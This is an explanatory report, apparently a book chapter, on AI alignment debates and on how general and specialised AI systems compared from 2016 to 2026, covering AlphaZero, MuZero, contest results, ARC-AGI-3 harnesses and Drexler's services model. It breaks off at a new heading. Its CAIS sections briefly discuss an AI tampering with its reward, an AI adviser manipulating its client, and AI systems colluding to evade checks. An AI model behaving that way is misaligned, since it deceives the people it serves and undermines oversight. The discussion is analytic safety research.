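Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, started from this possibility in *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016). He thought it plausible that people would build what he called "prosaic" AGI, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. A large neural network might reproduce the quick judgements people make without conscious reasoning. Engineers could connect it to simple mechanisms for memory and attention, and train the whole system to imitate people or with some variant of reinforcement learning.

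Christiano's imagined system matches neither of the original predictions. It would consist mainly of a single trained network, with a few other mechanisms around it, rather than a collection of special-purpose systems such as Deep Blue and Watson. Its learning method would have much in common with AIXI, the mathematical model of a reward-seeking agent, but nobody would derive the system from AIXI.

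He did not think anyone knew how to align such a system, meaning how to make it try to do what its operators want. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people care about, and imitation alone gives no obvious way to exceed human ability safely. He also did not expect that building the system would automatically reveal how to align it. Developers could end up with a very capable machine whose goals they understood no better than those of the networks they already had.

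The proposal removes much of the critic's complaint about MIRI, because researchers can experiment on existing networks and may find out within months if a method fails. It also addresses the objection that safety work must wait until the form of advanced AI is known, since the techniques are already in use. Christiano thought prosaic AGI deserved priority, even though AGI might need new ideas, because a prosaic version might come soon and leave little time to prepare.

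Its main risk is that a method that works on today's networks may fail on much more capable ones. MIRI's researchers had warned about this on their forum, and Christiano responded by looking for methods that would keep working as the learning algorithms improved. This requirement partly resembles the MIRI contributor's idea of designing around a standard that components must meet. But Christiano took trained networks as given, while MIRI first wanted to understand what good reasoning is.

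### Dewey's assessment of MIRI's work

By 2017, Daniel Dewey was leading work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given MIRI $500,000 the year before. In *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, Soares (So8res) acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's account of the grant was "quite critical". He had sent the foundation the four results from 2015 that MIRI considered most important. One of them showed that certain formal systems can reason about themselves without paradox.

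In July 2017 Dewey published a longer assessment, *My Current Thoughts on MIRI's "Highly Reliable Agent Design" Work*. In his summary, MIRI argued that people may be unable to correct an advanced AI system once it is running, and that even small mistakes in its design could be catastrophic. MIRI also argued that designers will probably make many mistakes without a satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide, so they need such an account first.

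Dewey accepted much of this but thought there was only about a 25 per cent chance that MIRI's work would apply to advanced AI systems. His evidence included AIXI and Solomonoff induction. He considered them very close to the kind of theory MIRI wanted, yet they did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. He also noted that the work had convinced fewer AI researchers than he would have expected if it were very promising, even among those who took the risks seriously.

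Dewey thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that other research was more promising, especially Christiano's idea that AI systems could learn from people how to reason. If a system learns good reasoning from examples, its designers may not need a complete theory of good reasoning, just as a teacher can train a good detective without one. Dewey put a question mark after both figures and said that parts of his assessment were very likely mistaken.

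A 25 per cent chance is not a reason to abandon a line of research if the benefit would be large and few people are working on it. MIRI had also set out to study what AIXI leaves out, which weakens Dewey's argument from AIXI. The theory may have failed to help engineers because idealised agents are the wrong subject, or because this particular idealisation omits too much. To find out which, MIRI would have had to fill some of the gaps and see whether engineers found the result more useful.

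It had made some progress on one of them. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which describes a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sets prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit without limit. Unlike AIXI, the method is computable, but far too slow for practical use. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further grant of $3.75 million over three years, citing a prominent machine learning researcher's very favourable review of the paper as one of its reasons.

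The AI Alignment Forum replaced MIRI's forum in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold linked the new forum's wider scope to changes in AI. By 2024 MIRI had moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication.

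## Specialised and general systems compared in games, mathematics and programming, 2016 to 2026

Between 2016 and 2026, engineers built both specialised systems and general learners for the same games, programming contests and mathematics problems, so people could compare the two directly. General methods won most of the comparisons, but the meaning of "general" varied. In games, it meant a learning method that people applied separately to each game, rather than one trained system that could play them all.

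### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It learned to judge positions first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its developers could not simply copy Deep Blue's approach to scoring positions because, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for it.

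AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It used no human games, starting with random moves and learning only from self-play. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. This shows that a program could play at that level without human games. It does not prove that human games had held AlphaGo back, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design.

Two months later, AlphaZero dropped most of what was specific to Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules of Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaGo Zero had got eight training examples from each position by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change how good a Go position is. This method fails in chess because pawns move only forwards, and AlphaZero did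 not use it. AlphaZero used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games.

The network takes a position *s* and returns two judgements:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here *p* gives a probability to each possible move, and *v* estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A Monte Carlo tree search then samples lines of play, as in the AIXI approximation, but it also favours moves that the network rates highly. The share of samples that begin with each move, written π, is usually a better guide than *p*, because it takes account of where the moves lead. When the game ends with the result *z*, training adjusts the network to reduce

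(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 40 per cent, but the search chose it in 600 of 800 samples, or 75 per cent. Suppose also that *v* was 0.2 and the program went on to win. Training then moves the probability towards 75 per cent and the estimate towards 1. The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network a better example to learn from. Nothing in this loop is specific to chess.

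Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against the best available program for each game, with one minute for each move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, a champion chess program | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, a champion shogi program | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, but AlphaZero's neural network made up for searching nearly 900 times fewer positions. The size of its victory is open to dispute because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's own chips for neural networks, while Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only a gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but that training used 5,000 chips to generate practice games.

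DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. The network that beat Stockfish at chess could not play Go, so each finished program was still a special-purpose system.

MuZero, in 2019, dispensed with the rules. AlphaZero's search needs them to work out which position follows each move it considers. In place of the rules, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, used three functions that the program learns together:

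s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function *h* turns recent observations, such as the last few screens of a video game, into an internal state s⁰. Given a state and an imagined action aᵏ, *g* predicts the reward and the next internal state. Then *f* evaluates that state, much as AlphaZero's network evaluates a board. To look three moves ahead, the program applies *g* three times without using the real game. It still needs the game to supply the legal moves in the current position.

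MuZero's training corrects only the predicted rewards, values and moves. Its internal state does not have to resemble a board or a screen, so it can leave out details that do not affect the score. The Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI also learned a model and planned by sampling, but its model had to predict every bit of the next observation. MuZero shows how much an agent that plans with a learned model can gain from a better predictor, although it builds on AlphaZero, not AIXI.

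MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also played 57 Atari games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them. In the median game, it outscored random play by about 20 times as much as a human tester did. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A version that reused old experience more thoroughly reached seven times the human margin with 200 million frames, or about five and a half weeks of play.

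The value of search varied from game to game. In Go, MuZero kept improving with longer searches, up to ten seconds, although its searches in training had taken about a tenth of a second. In the Atari games, the gains levelled off at around 100 sampled lines, and the network played well with almost no search, apparently because it had learned much of what the search could add by the end of training.

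In MuZero's learned model, each action had one definite result. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it separately for each game and did not apply it to games with hidden information, such as poker. DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a more literal attempt at a single system. One network with one set of learned values played Atari games, described pictures and stacked blocks with a robot arm. On about 450 of 604 tasks, it reached at least half of an expert's score. At this stage, the general system depended on specialised agents for many of its training examples and performed worse than they did.

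### Stockfish after AlphaZero

Volunteers soon built Leela Chess Zero, an open program that uses AlphaZero's method, and it beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and 2020. In August 2020, the Stockfish developers added a small neural network to score positions. It uses basic facts about the position, whereas the older scoring method used chess concepts that experts had defined by hand. The network learned from millions of positions that the program had already scored by searching ahead.

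The design came from shogi programs. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its last calculation instead of starting again, which an ordinary processor can do very quickly. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the new version examined more than 50 million positions a second, about half as many as before. Despite the slower search, the claimed gain was 100 Elo points, enough to score about 64 per cent against an otherwise equal opponent.

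Leela's developers then helped improve the training of Stockfish's network, and Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points stronger than the early 2016 version. In 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted the last of the hand-written scoring but kept the search, which still uses many rules of thumb designed for chess. Volunteers' computers have tested changes to the program in more than ten billion games.

Stockfish has won every championship final since its second loss to Leela, and in November 2026 it was still the strongest chess program for ordinary processors. This specialised hybrid stayed ahead of a more general method partly by adopting parts of it. But Stockfish only plays chess, and its developers would have to start almost from scratch to do the same for Go.

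### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) used results like AlphaGo's to argue that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. In Sutton's account, building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, and a method based on search or learning does better as computing becomes cheaper.

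Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" includes chess and Go among its examples. Another is a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, where entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Computer vision researchers also gave up hand-designed methods of finding edges and shapes and turned to networks that learn which features to detect.

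This counts against having people design each part of a superintelligence, as engineers did with Watson, but it does not show that the finished system will be simple inside. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and Minsky would have agreed. They differ about who should supply that complexity. Sutton wants designers to build in only the methods that can discover it, so a trained network full of specialised tricks could fit both men's views.

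One objection is that search succeeds only with good rules of thumb. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position has about 250, so looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million lines in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Deep search worked for Deep Blue because its engineers had programmed it to recognise good positions. Nobody could do this for Go, and faster computers alone would not have helped much. AlphaZero's results also support the objection, since it beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions.

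The objection works against search alone, but Sutton's lesson also covers learning, and AlphaZero learned its rules of thumb. The hand-made rules in Stockfish's search are harder to reconcile with the lesson, since they are still in use after years of cheaper computing. Sutton could reply that he was writing about the long run, but that makes his claim hard to refute.

### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), in which OpenAI tested its own systems, compares hand-made and learned methods more closely. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI gave o1, a general reasoning model, extra training on programming and a hand-made contest strategy, and entered the result, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school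 students. The later model o3 had no hand-made strategy.

The contest has six problems, each divided into subtasks, and a maximum score of 600. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best score on each subtask counts. For every subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote test inputs, and the surrounding software grouped candidates that gave the same outputs on all of them. The software then ranked the groups using a learned score and penalties for failed tests, with weights that OpenAI had tuned on earlier contests, and submitted the most promising candidates, starting with the hardest subtasks.

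| System | Submissions per problem | Strategy for choosing submissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | Random choice | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-made strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | None | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | The 50 longest attempts | 396 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. Choosing submissions with the hand-made strategy scored 57 points more than choosing them at random, but o1-ioi still placed in the middle of the human field. Its higher score when allowed 10,000 submissions shows that it had often written a good program but not selected it for submission.

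For o3, OpenAI sampled only about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had done the most computation. During reinforcement learning, the model had learned to check its own work. On hard problems, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' answers on small cases. OpenAI's engineers had designed similar testing themselves for o1-ioi.

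Ratings on the contest website Codeforces show the same pattern. The general o1 was rated 1,673. Extra training on programming raised this to 1,807, a simple filter for failed tests to 2,092, and the full strategy to 2,214. An early version of o3 reached 2,724, better than 99.8 per cent of competitors.

OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made the hand-made strategy unnecessary. The comparison does not quite prove this, because o3 also had much more training than o1-ioi. It also did not include o3 with the hand-made strategy added, which might have scored higher still. OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, although it checked that the problems were not in the training data. The results do show that one more round of general training can help as much as a large set of specialised additions.

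Specialised additions still helped people with weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn, much as o1-ioi had done. This helped a freely available model, gpt-oss-120b, reach the gold medal standard on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) described another specialised pipeline, with its own collection of problems, further training and repeated correction of answers.

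A contest strategy is less useful for ordinary work. The grouping and ranking in o1-ioi rely on precise rules, sample tests and many chances to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also tested o1 on 65 larger programming projects, and the model completed 64 per cent of them at the first attempt. These projects came without public tests, so a strategy built around such tests could not have been used on them.

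### Mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, worth 42 points in total. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. Lean determined which steps were valid and whether a proof was complete, much as the rules of a board game determine which moves are legal and whether a player has won. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Its language model suggested points and lines to add to the diagram, and a deduction program worked out what followed from them.

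The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a general reasoning model had scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both models read that year's problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The Olympiad's graders marked the answers from Google DeepMind's model, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its model's answers.

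The general models had clearly removed the translation step and most of the waiting, but it is less clear that they were better at mathematics than the best specialised systems of the same year. The company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle also solved five of the six problems in 2025, with proofs checked by Lean. Google DeepMind's model had some specialised help, including a collection of good solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems.

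In 2026 the comparison moved to research mathematics. OpenAI reported that its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that in any network of points and lines that stays connected when any single line is removed, one can choose closed loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them.

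Genewein and colleagues list further results, including a proof from OpenAI that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI system produced in a single batch. OpenAI published 722 such manuscripts in October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and warned that those without a formal proof could contain errors.

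Formal methods are still used because much of this record consists of companies' claims about their own systems, and mathematicians need time to check long proofs. In 2024 a specialised system had to work in Lean from the beginning. By late 2026, a general model could work in ordinary language and have the finished proof checked in Lean, a narrow program that still determined whether the proof was accepted.

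A hybrid system has also outperformed a specialised one. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which used a version of AlphaZero's method, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve improved on several of AlphaTensor's results. It combined general language models that rewrote programs, an automatic test that scored the programs and a procedure that kept the best ones. People could use it on other problems by supplying a different test.

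### One model with two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and a loop of steps. It can greatly change a model's score, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. In this benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each action, it keeps only the notes the model has chosen to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory management. It also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and, when the record grows too long, replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

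| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best result with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Without its earlier reasoning, a model has to work out the game again from its notes at every step.

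OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness ARC Prize used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

The most surprising result in the table is that the change of harness raised the score by more than 60 points even at the no-reasoning setting, where there should be little private reasoning to keep. A fuller record of the game may account for much of the gain, but the published scores do not separate its effect from that of keeping the reasoning.

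TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The two scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, and changing the harness then raised it to 99.9. The gain cannot be divided into 55 points for the model and 37 for the harness, because each makes the other more useful. The same memory features raised the weaker model's score to only 38.3 per cent, although on a different set of games.

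The results support a hybrid in which the Provider Adapter lets one general learner use what it has already worked out. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so it does not resemble Deep Blue's scoring features or Watson's many analysers. An assembly of specialists would instead divide the thinking among parts with different knowledge.

The model can also build its own specialists. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for the guards' patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra wrote these programs while learning the game, whereas people had designed Stanley's thirty modules over many months.

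ARC Prize does not regard Astra as an AGI. The games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize also thinks that a true AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

### Proteins and the weather

Specialised systems have kept their lead in some scientific fields. AlphaFold won the main international test of protein structure prediction in 2020 by a wide margin, and its developers have since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The current version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs, but it still can't do tasks outside biochemistry, such as writing a contract.

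In weather prediction, specialised neural networks competed with another kind of specialised program, a physics-based simulation of the atmosphere. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, a network trained on about 40 years of weather records, was more accurate than the leading simulation on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own trained model into regular service in February 2025 but continued to run its simulation. The networks still rely on the simulation, which helped to produce the records they are trained on and helps to produce the estimate of current weather from which they start.

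These fields favour a specialist because they have large amounts of data, in the form of measurements rather than text, and a precise target. Mathematics and programming contests both reward long chains of careful reasoning, but practice at algebra or programming probably does little to help a system predict rainfall. A language model can also call a weather model as a tool, just as it calls a calculator, so its developers have little reason to make it forecast rain unaided.

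A superintelligence might therefore include AlphaFold or a similar system. This would make it a hybrid, but one under the control of a general model if that model selected the problems for the specialised system and determined how to use the results.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the case for specialisation

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it does not. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see what they are unable to do. He gave the example of chess, which people play poorly because they cannot remember enough lines of play.

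Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but held that a brain, like an AI foundation model, can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also more struck that people had invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than that they were weak at playing it.

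Hassabis and LeCun can both be right, because they set different standards for "general". A home computer from the 1980s would meet Hassabis's standard, since it could compute anything computable given unlimited time and memory. No finite system can meet LeCun's, which requires doing well at every conceivable task. Predictions about superintelligence need a standard between these two, based on how many of the tasks people care about one system can learn and what resources it needs compared with separate specialists.

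Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues took up this question in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that researchers should stop aiming for AGI. They appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems and to limited resources. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over endlessly many tasks has almost none for each. Training a network on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. The four researchers do not expect one AI to be the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

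The argument from resources is strongest when the tasks have little in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that practice on one task sometimes helps with another, in which case energy spent on the first benefits both. The programming results suggest that this benefit can be large, since a general model with more training outscored an earlier model that had specialised in contests. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example, AlphaFold, supports their argument better.

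Those who predict combinations of special-purpose systems also accept the bitter lesson, but they distinguish knowing about a field from specialising in it. They expect that as computing power grows, designers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaFold 3 is an example. Its designers replaced a component built around the geometry of amino acids with a more general method that places atoms directly, but the system still works only on molecules.

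Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal that is less specialised than their title suggests. A superhuman adaptable intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. A single system that could do this without anyone redesigning it would be a general agent. Goldfeder and colleagues expect such adaptability to need several kinds of model working together, so they are predicting a general agent that is also a hybrid.

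They doubt that today's language models will lead there, partly because these models produce text one piece at a time and their errors accumulate. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a text of 1,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. The formula assumes that the model never notices and repairs a mistake, but OpenAI's o3 did both when it compared its programs with simpler ones.

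The two sides sounded closer together at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI and LeCun denied that large language models were a path to it (Fortune, 2026). Later that year, according to The Decoder, Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, took a middle position. He thought the models' reasoning was becoming more general, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

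Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to measure intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills. ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to this, and seven months after their paper, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of the benchmark's levels. This is some evidence against their doubts about language models. But Astra stored what it learned about a maze in its notes and the record of that game, whereas a person who learns chess can still play a year later.

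## Superintelligence as a set of services or a group of agents, 2015 to 2026

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that superhuman ability could come from a large set of AI services, each with a limited job, rather than from a single system. He developed the idea in two reports for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. By 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind were applying similar reasoning to groups of AI agents that trade and cooperate.

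### Specialists made from a general learner

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumed a situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, and companies will use them anyway. He also assumed that nobody has worked out how to make a superintelligent agent safe. He wanted an interim method that would let people use such systems at low risk while they looked for a full solution.

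His minimum description length (MDL) method separates the ability to learn from what a system has learned. If developers can tell an AI system to make another system smarter, they can also tell it to make one smaller, while requiring that the smaller system still pass a wide range of tests after suitable teaching. Because the teaching comes before the tests, the smaller system has to keep its ability to learn but can discard most of its knowledge.

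Vocabulary would be among the first things compression removed, because it takes up a lot of space and a teacher can easily supply it again. Drexler noted that infants start with no vocabulary and can still grow up to be professors. A system that had lost its vocabulary could not recover it by reasoning, since logic does not determine whether the people outside speak Chinese or English. It could not recover history or much of biology that way either. A detailed plan for acting in the world also has to contain facts of this kind, so Drexler expected compression to remove any such plan.

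People would then copy the compressed learner and teach each copy one field, keeping a record of what they taught it. One copy might learn aerodynamics and another heat flow, but neither would learn politics. A second round of compression could remove a trained copy's ability to learn. Restarting it from the same saved state before every job would also stop it from accumulating information about the outside world.

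Narrow specialists are of limited use alone, so the last step is to combine them. If an engineer wants a lighter aircraft wing, one program in the system Drexler sketched discusses the request with her in words and drawings, and another turns it into a formal list of loads, temperatures and dimensions. Several programs propose designs, and others test them in simulation and score them. A curator stores the best new designs in a catalogue for later jobs. The programs that design the wing receive a physics problem and need no information about the engineer or her company.

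The method depends on the first system doing the compression faithfully. Drexler assumed that systems would learn to improve AI before they became dangerous agents, or that developers could restart from an earlier saved version. He also warned that people could combine safe parts into a risky whole. He saw no sharp boundary between designing a circuit and planning a strategy, both of which consist of finding means to an end.

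### Research and development as a set of services

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from how people develop AI. As AI progresses, software takes over more human tasks. These tasks include the parts of AI research and development that software cannot yet do, so progress in AI will gradually automate them too.

Drexler thought that partial automation would speed up AI progress long before full automation arrived. For example, if developing a new model takes 100 days and software speeds up 60 days' worth of the work tenfold, the job takes 6 + 40 = 46 days. If software later speeds up 95 days' worth, the job takes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 days, about a third of which is human work. By 2017 programs could already search for better network designs, but people had to define which designs to consider. Drexler expected AI research to depend on this kind of human insight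 for some time.

In this account, the technology as a whole improves because some systems help to build others, without any agent rewriting itself. Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a range of services that eventually covers nearly every task, including developing new services.

For example, a hospital might need software to detect a rare eye disease. One service interprets the request and checks what kind of camera the hospital uses. Others suggest a design, build it and test it, and another monitors the finished product and collects the doctors' complaints. Together, the services can produce whatever is missing, so no single system has to be able to do everything. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler said that the "comprehensive" in CAIS has the same role as the "general" in AGI. He described agents as useful products of this technology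 but did not consider them central to it.

In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he describes the argument as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It is harder to test because it both forecasts an outcome and recommends it. If developers build open-ended agents instead, the forecast will have been wrong, but the recommendation may still have been good.

Drexler also kept development separate from use. A self-driving car can run a fixed version of its software while a central team collects the whole fleet's experience, perhaps millions of miles a day, and uses it to prepare the next version. The car does not need to be able to redesign itself, and testers can examine software that will not change after they approve it. AIXI, by contrast, learns from every observation for as long as it acts, so nobody could test a finished version of it.

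### The translation example

Drexler used translation to show that a service could know a great deal about the world without being dangerous. The German word *Mutter* means both "mother" and the kind of "nut" that fits a bolt. A translator who finds *Die Mutter sitzt fest* in a repair manual should write "The nut is stuck", and has to know something about machinery to be sure. Difficult texts might call for superhuman knowledge of psychology, chemistry or history.

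The task is still small, and it ends when the system returns a translation. Suppose that developers score each system on the quality of a single translation, out of 100, and subtract one point for every second of computing. One system produces a translation worth 95 points in two seconds, so it scores 93. Another produces the same translation but spends one more second working out how to influence the user's next request, so it scores 92. Training that rewards quality and efficiency will favour the first system, because the extra planning does not improve the translation. Drexler concluded that even superhuman knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour.

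The short task also removes most of the reason to tamper with a reward. The cleaning robot in the earlier example gained from tampering only if it planned far enough ahead, and a system that values nothing after the current translation has no reason to plan that far.

This argument depends on how the company scores the system. If the company rewarded it for keeping subscribers for a year, the third second might be worth using. The argument also assumes that training will remove the planning, which may not happen if the planning uses few resources or helps with other tasks.

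### What Drexler concluded about safety

Drexler thought developers would have little reason to build a self-modifying general agent, since services that develop services could do the same work. He also expected very capable services to exist before such an agent, and some of them could protect against any dangerous agent built later.

Even if nobody can understand a neural network's internal workings, people can control what information it receives, how much computing power it gets and which other systems it can reach. A separate model trained on news reports, legal texts, novels and advice columns could predict whether people would approve of a plan. If a delivery service planned to drive through red lights to save time, this model could flag the plan before anyone carried it out.

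An AI adviser rewarded for how well a client's business does has a reason to manipulate the client into the decisions it prefers. Drexler suggested asking the adviser for several options, each with projected costs, benefits and risks. Developers could then reward the adviser for accurate projections, whichever option the client chose. He conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

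He also held that designers could easily prevent superintelligent question-answering systems from colluding, because collusion is fragile. Designers could then use some systems to check others.

Drexler did not claim that services would be safe in general, because people could use them to do harm, to make addictive products or to build the dangerous agents he hoped to avoid. He thought the problem of what AI systems might choose to do was relatively tractable, which left the question of what people would do with them. He also wanted more research on how to prevent a set of services from starting to behave like an agent.

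### Competition from agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools. A tool that only makes recommendations has to wait for a person to approve them. If a trading program finds 1,000 opportunities an hour and its supervisor can approve 60, a rival that trades without approval will make more money. Branwen also thought agents would become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem.

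CAIS allows for agents with bounded tasks, so the two men disagreed less than it seems. Their disagreement is about how far up an organisation automation will go. Drexler expected competition to create little pressure to hand over strategic decisions to AI. A company's board may meet once a month, so it has time to read advice and question it, while nobody can approve trades one by one.

By 2026, developers were giving AI systems long jobs. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The example supports Branwen's point about speed, since a person who approved every line would have taken far longer. But the job had a definite end, so it was also a bounded service in Drexler's sense.

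An open-ended agent may still appeal to someone who wants money more than any particular service, even though other people might gain nothing from it or be worse off. The owner could tell it to earn as much as possible and let it choose how.

### Separate services or one integrated learner

Richard Ngo discussed CAIS with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought the ideas were important but doubted many of the conclusions. One reason for doubt is that an integrated system may learn better than separate ones, because what it learns from one task can improve its work on another.

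The translation example itself supports this view. If the best translator needs to understand engineering, law and chemistry, its developers have to pay for nearly all the training that an engineering or legal adviser would need. Training three such systems from scratch would be wasteful when the developers could train one and sell it as three services.

This is roughly what happened with large language models. In 2023 Drexler thought that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. He had defined a service by what it does, whatever kind of system provides it, so one general model that translates, writes programs and gives legal advice can count as three services. CAIS is therefore compatible with the success of general models, but it is of little use for predicting whether the systems behind the services will be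 specialised.

### Harm from a set of services

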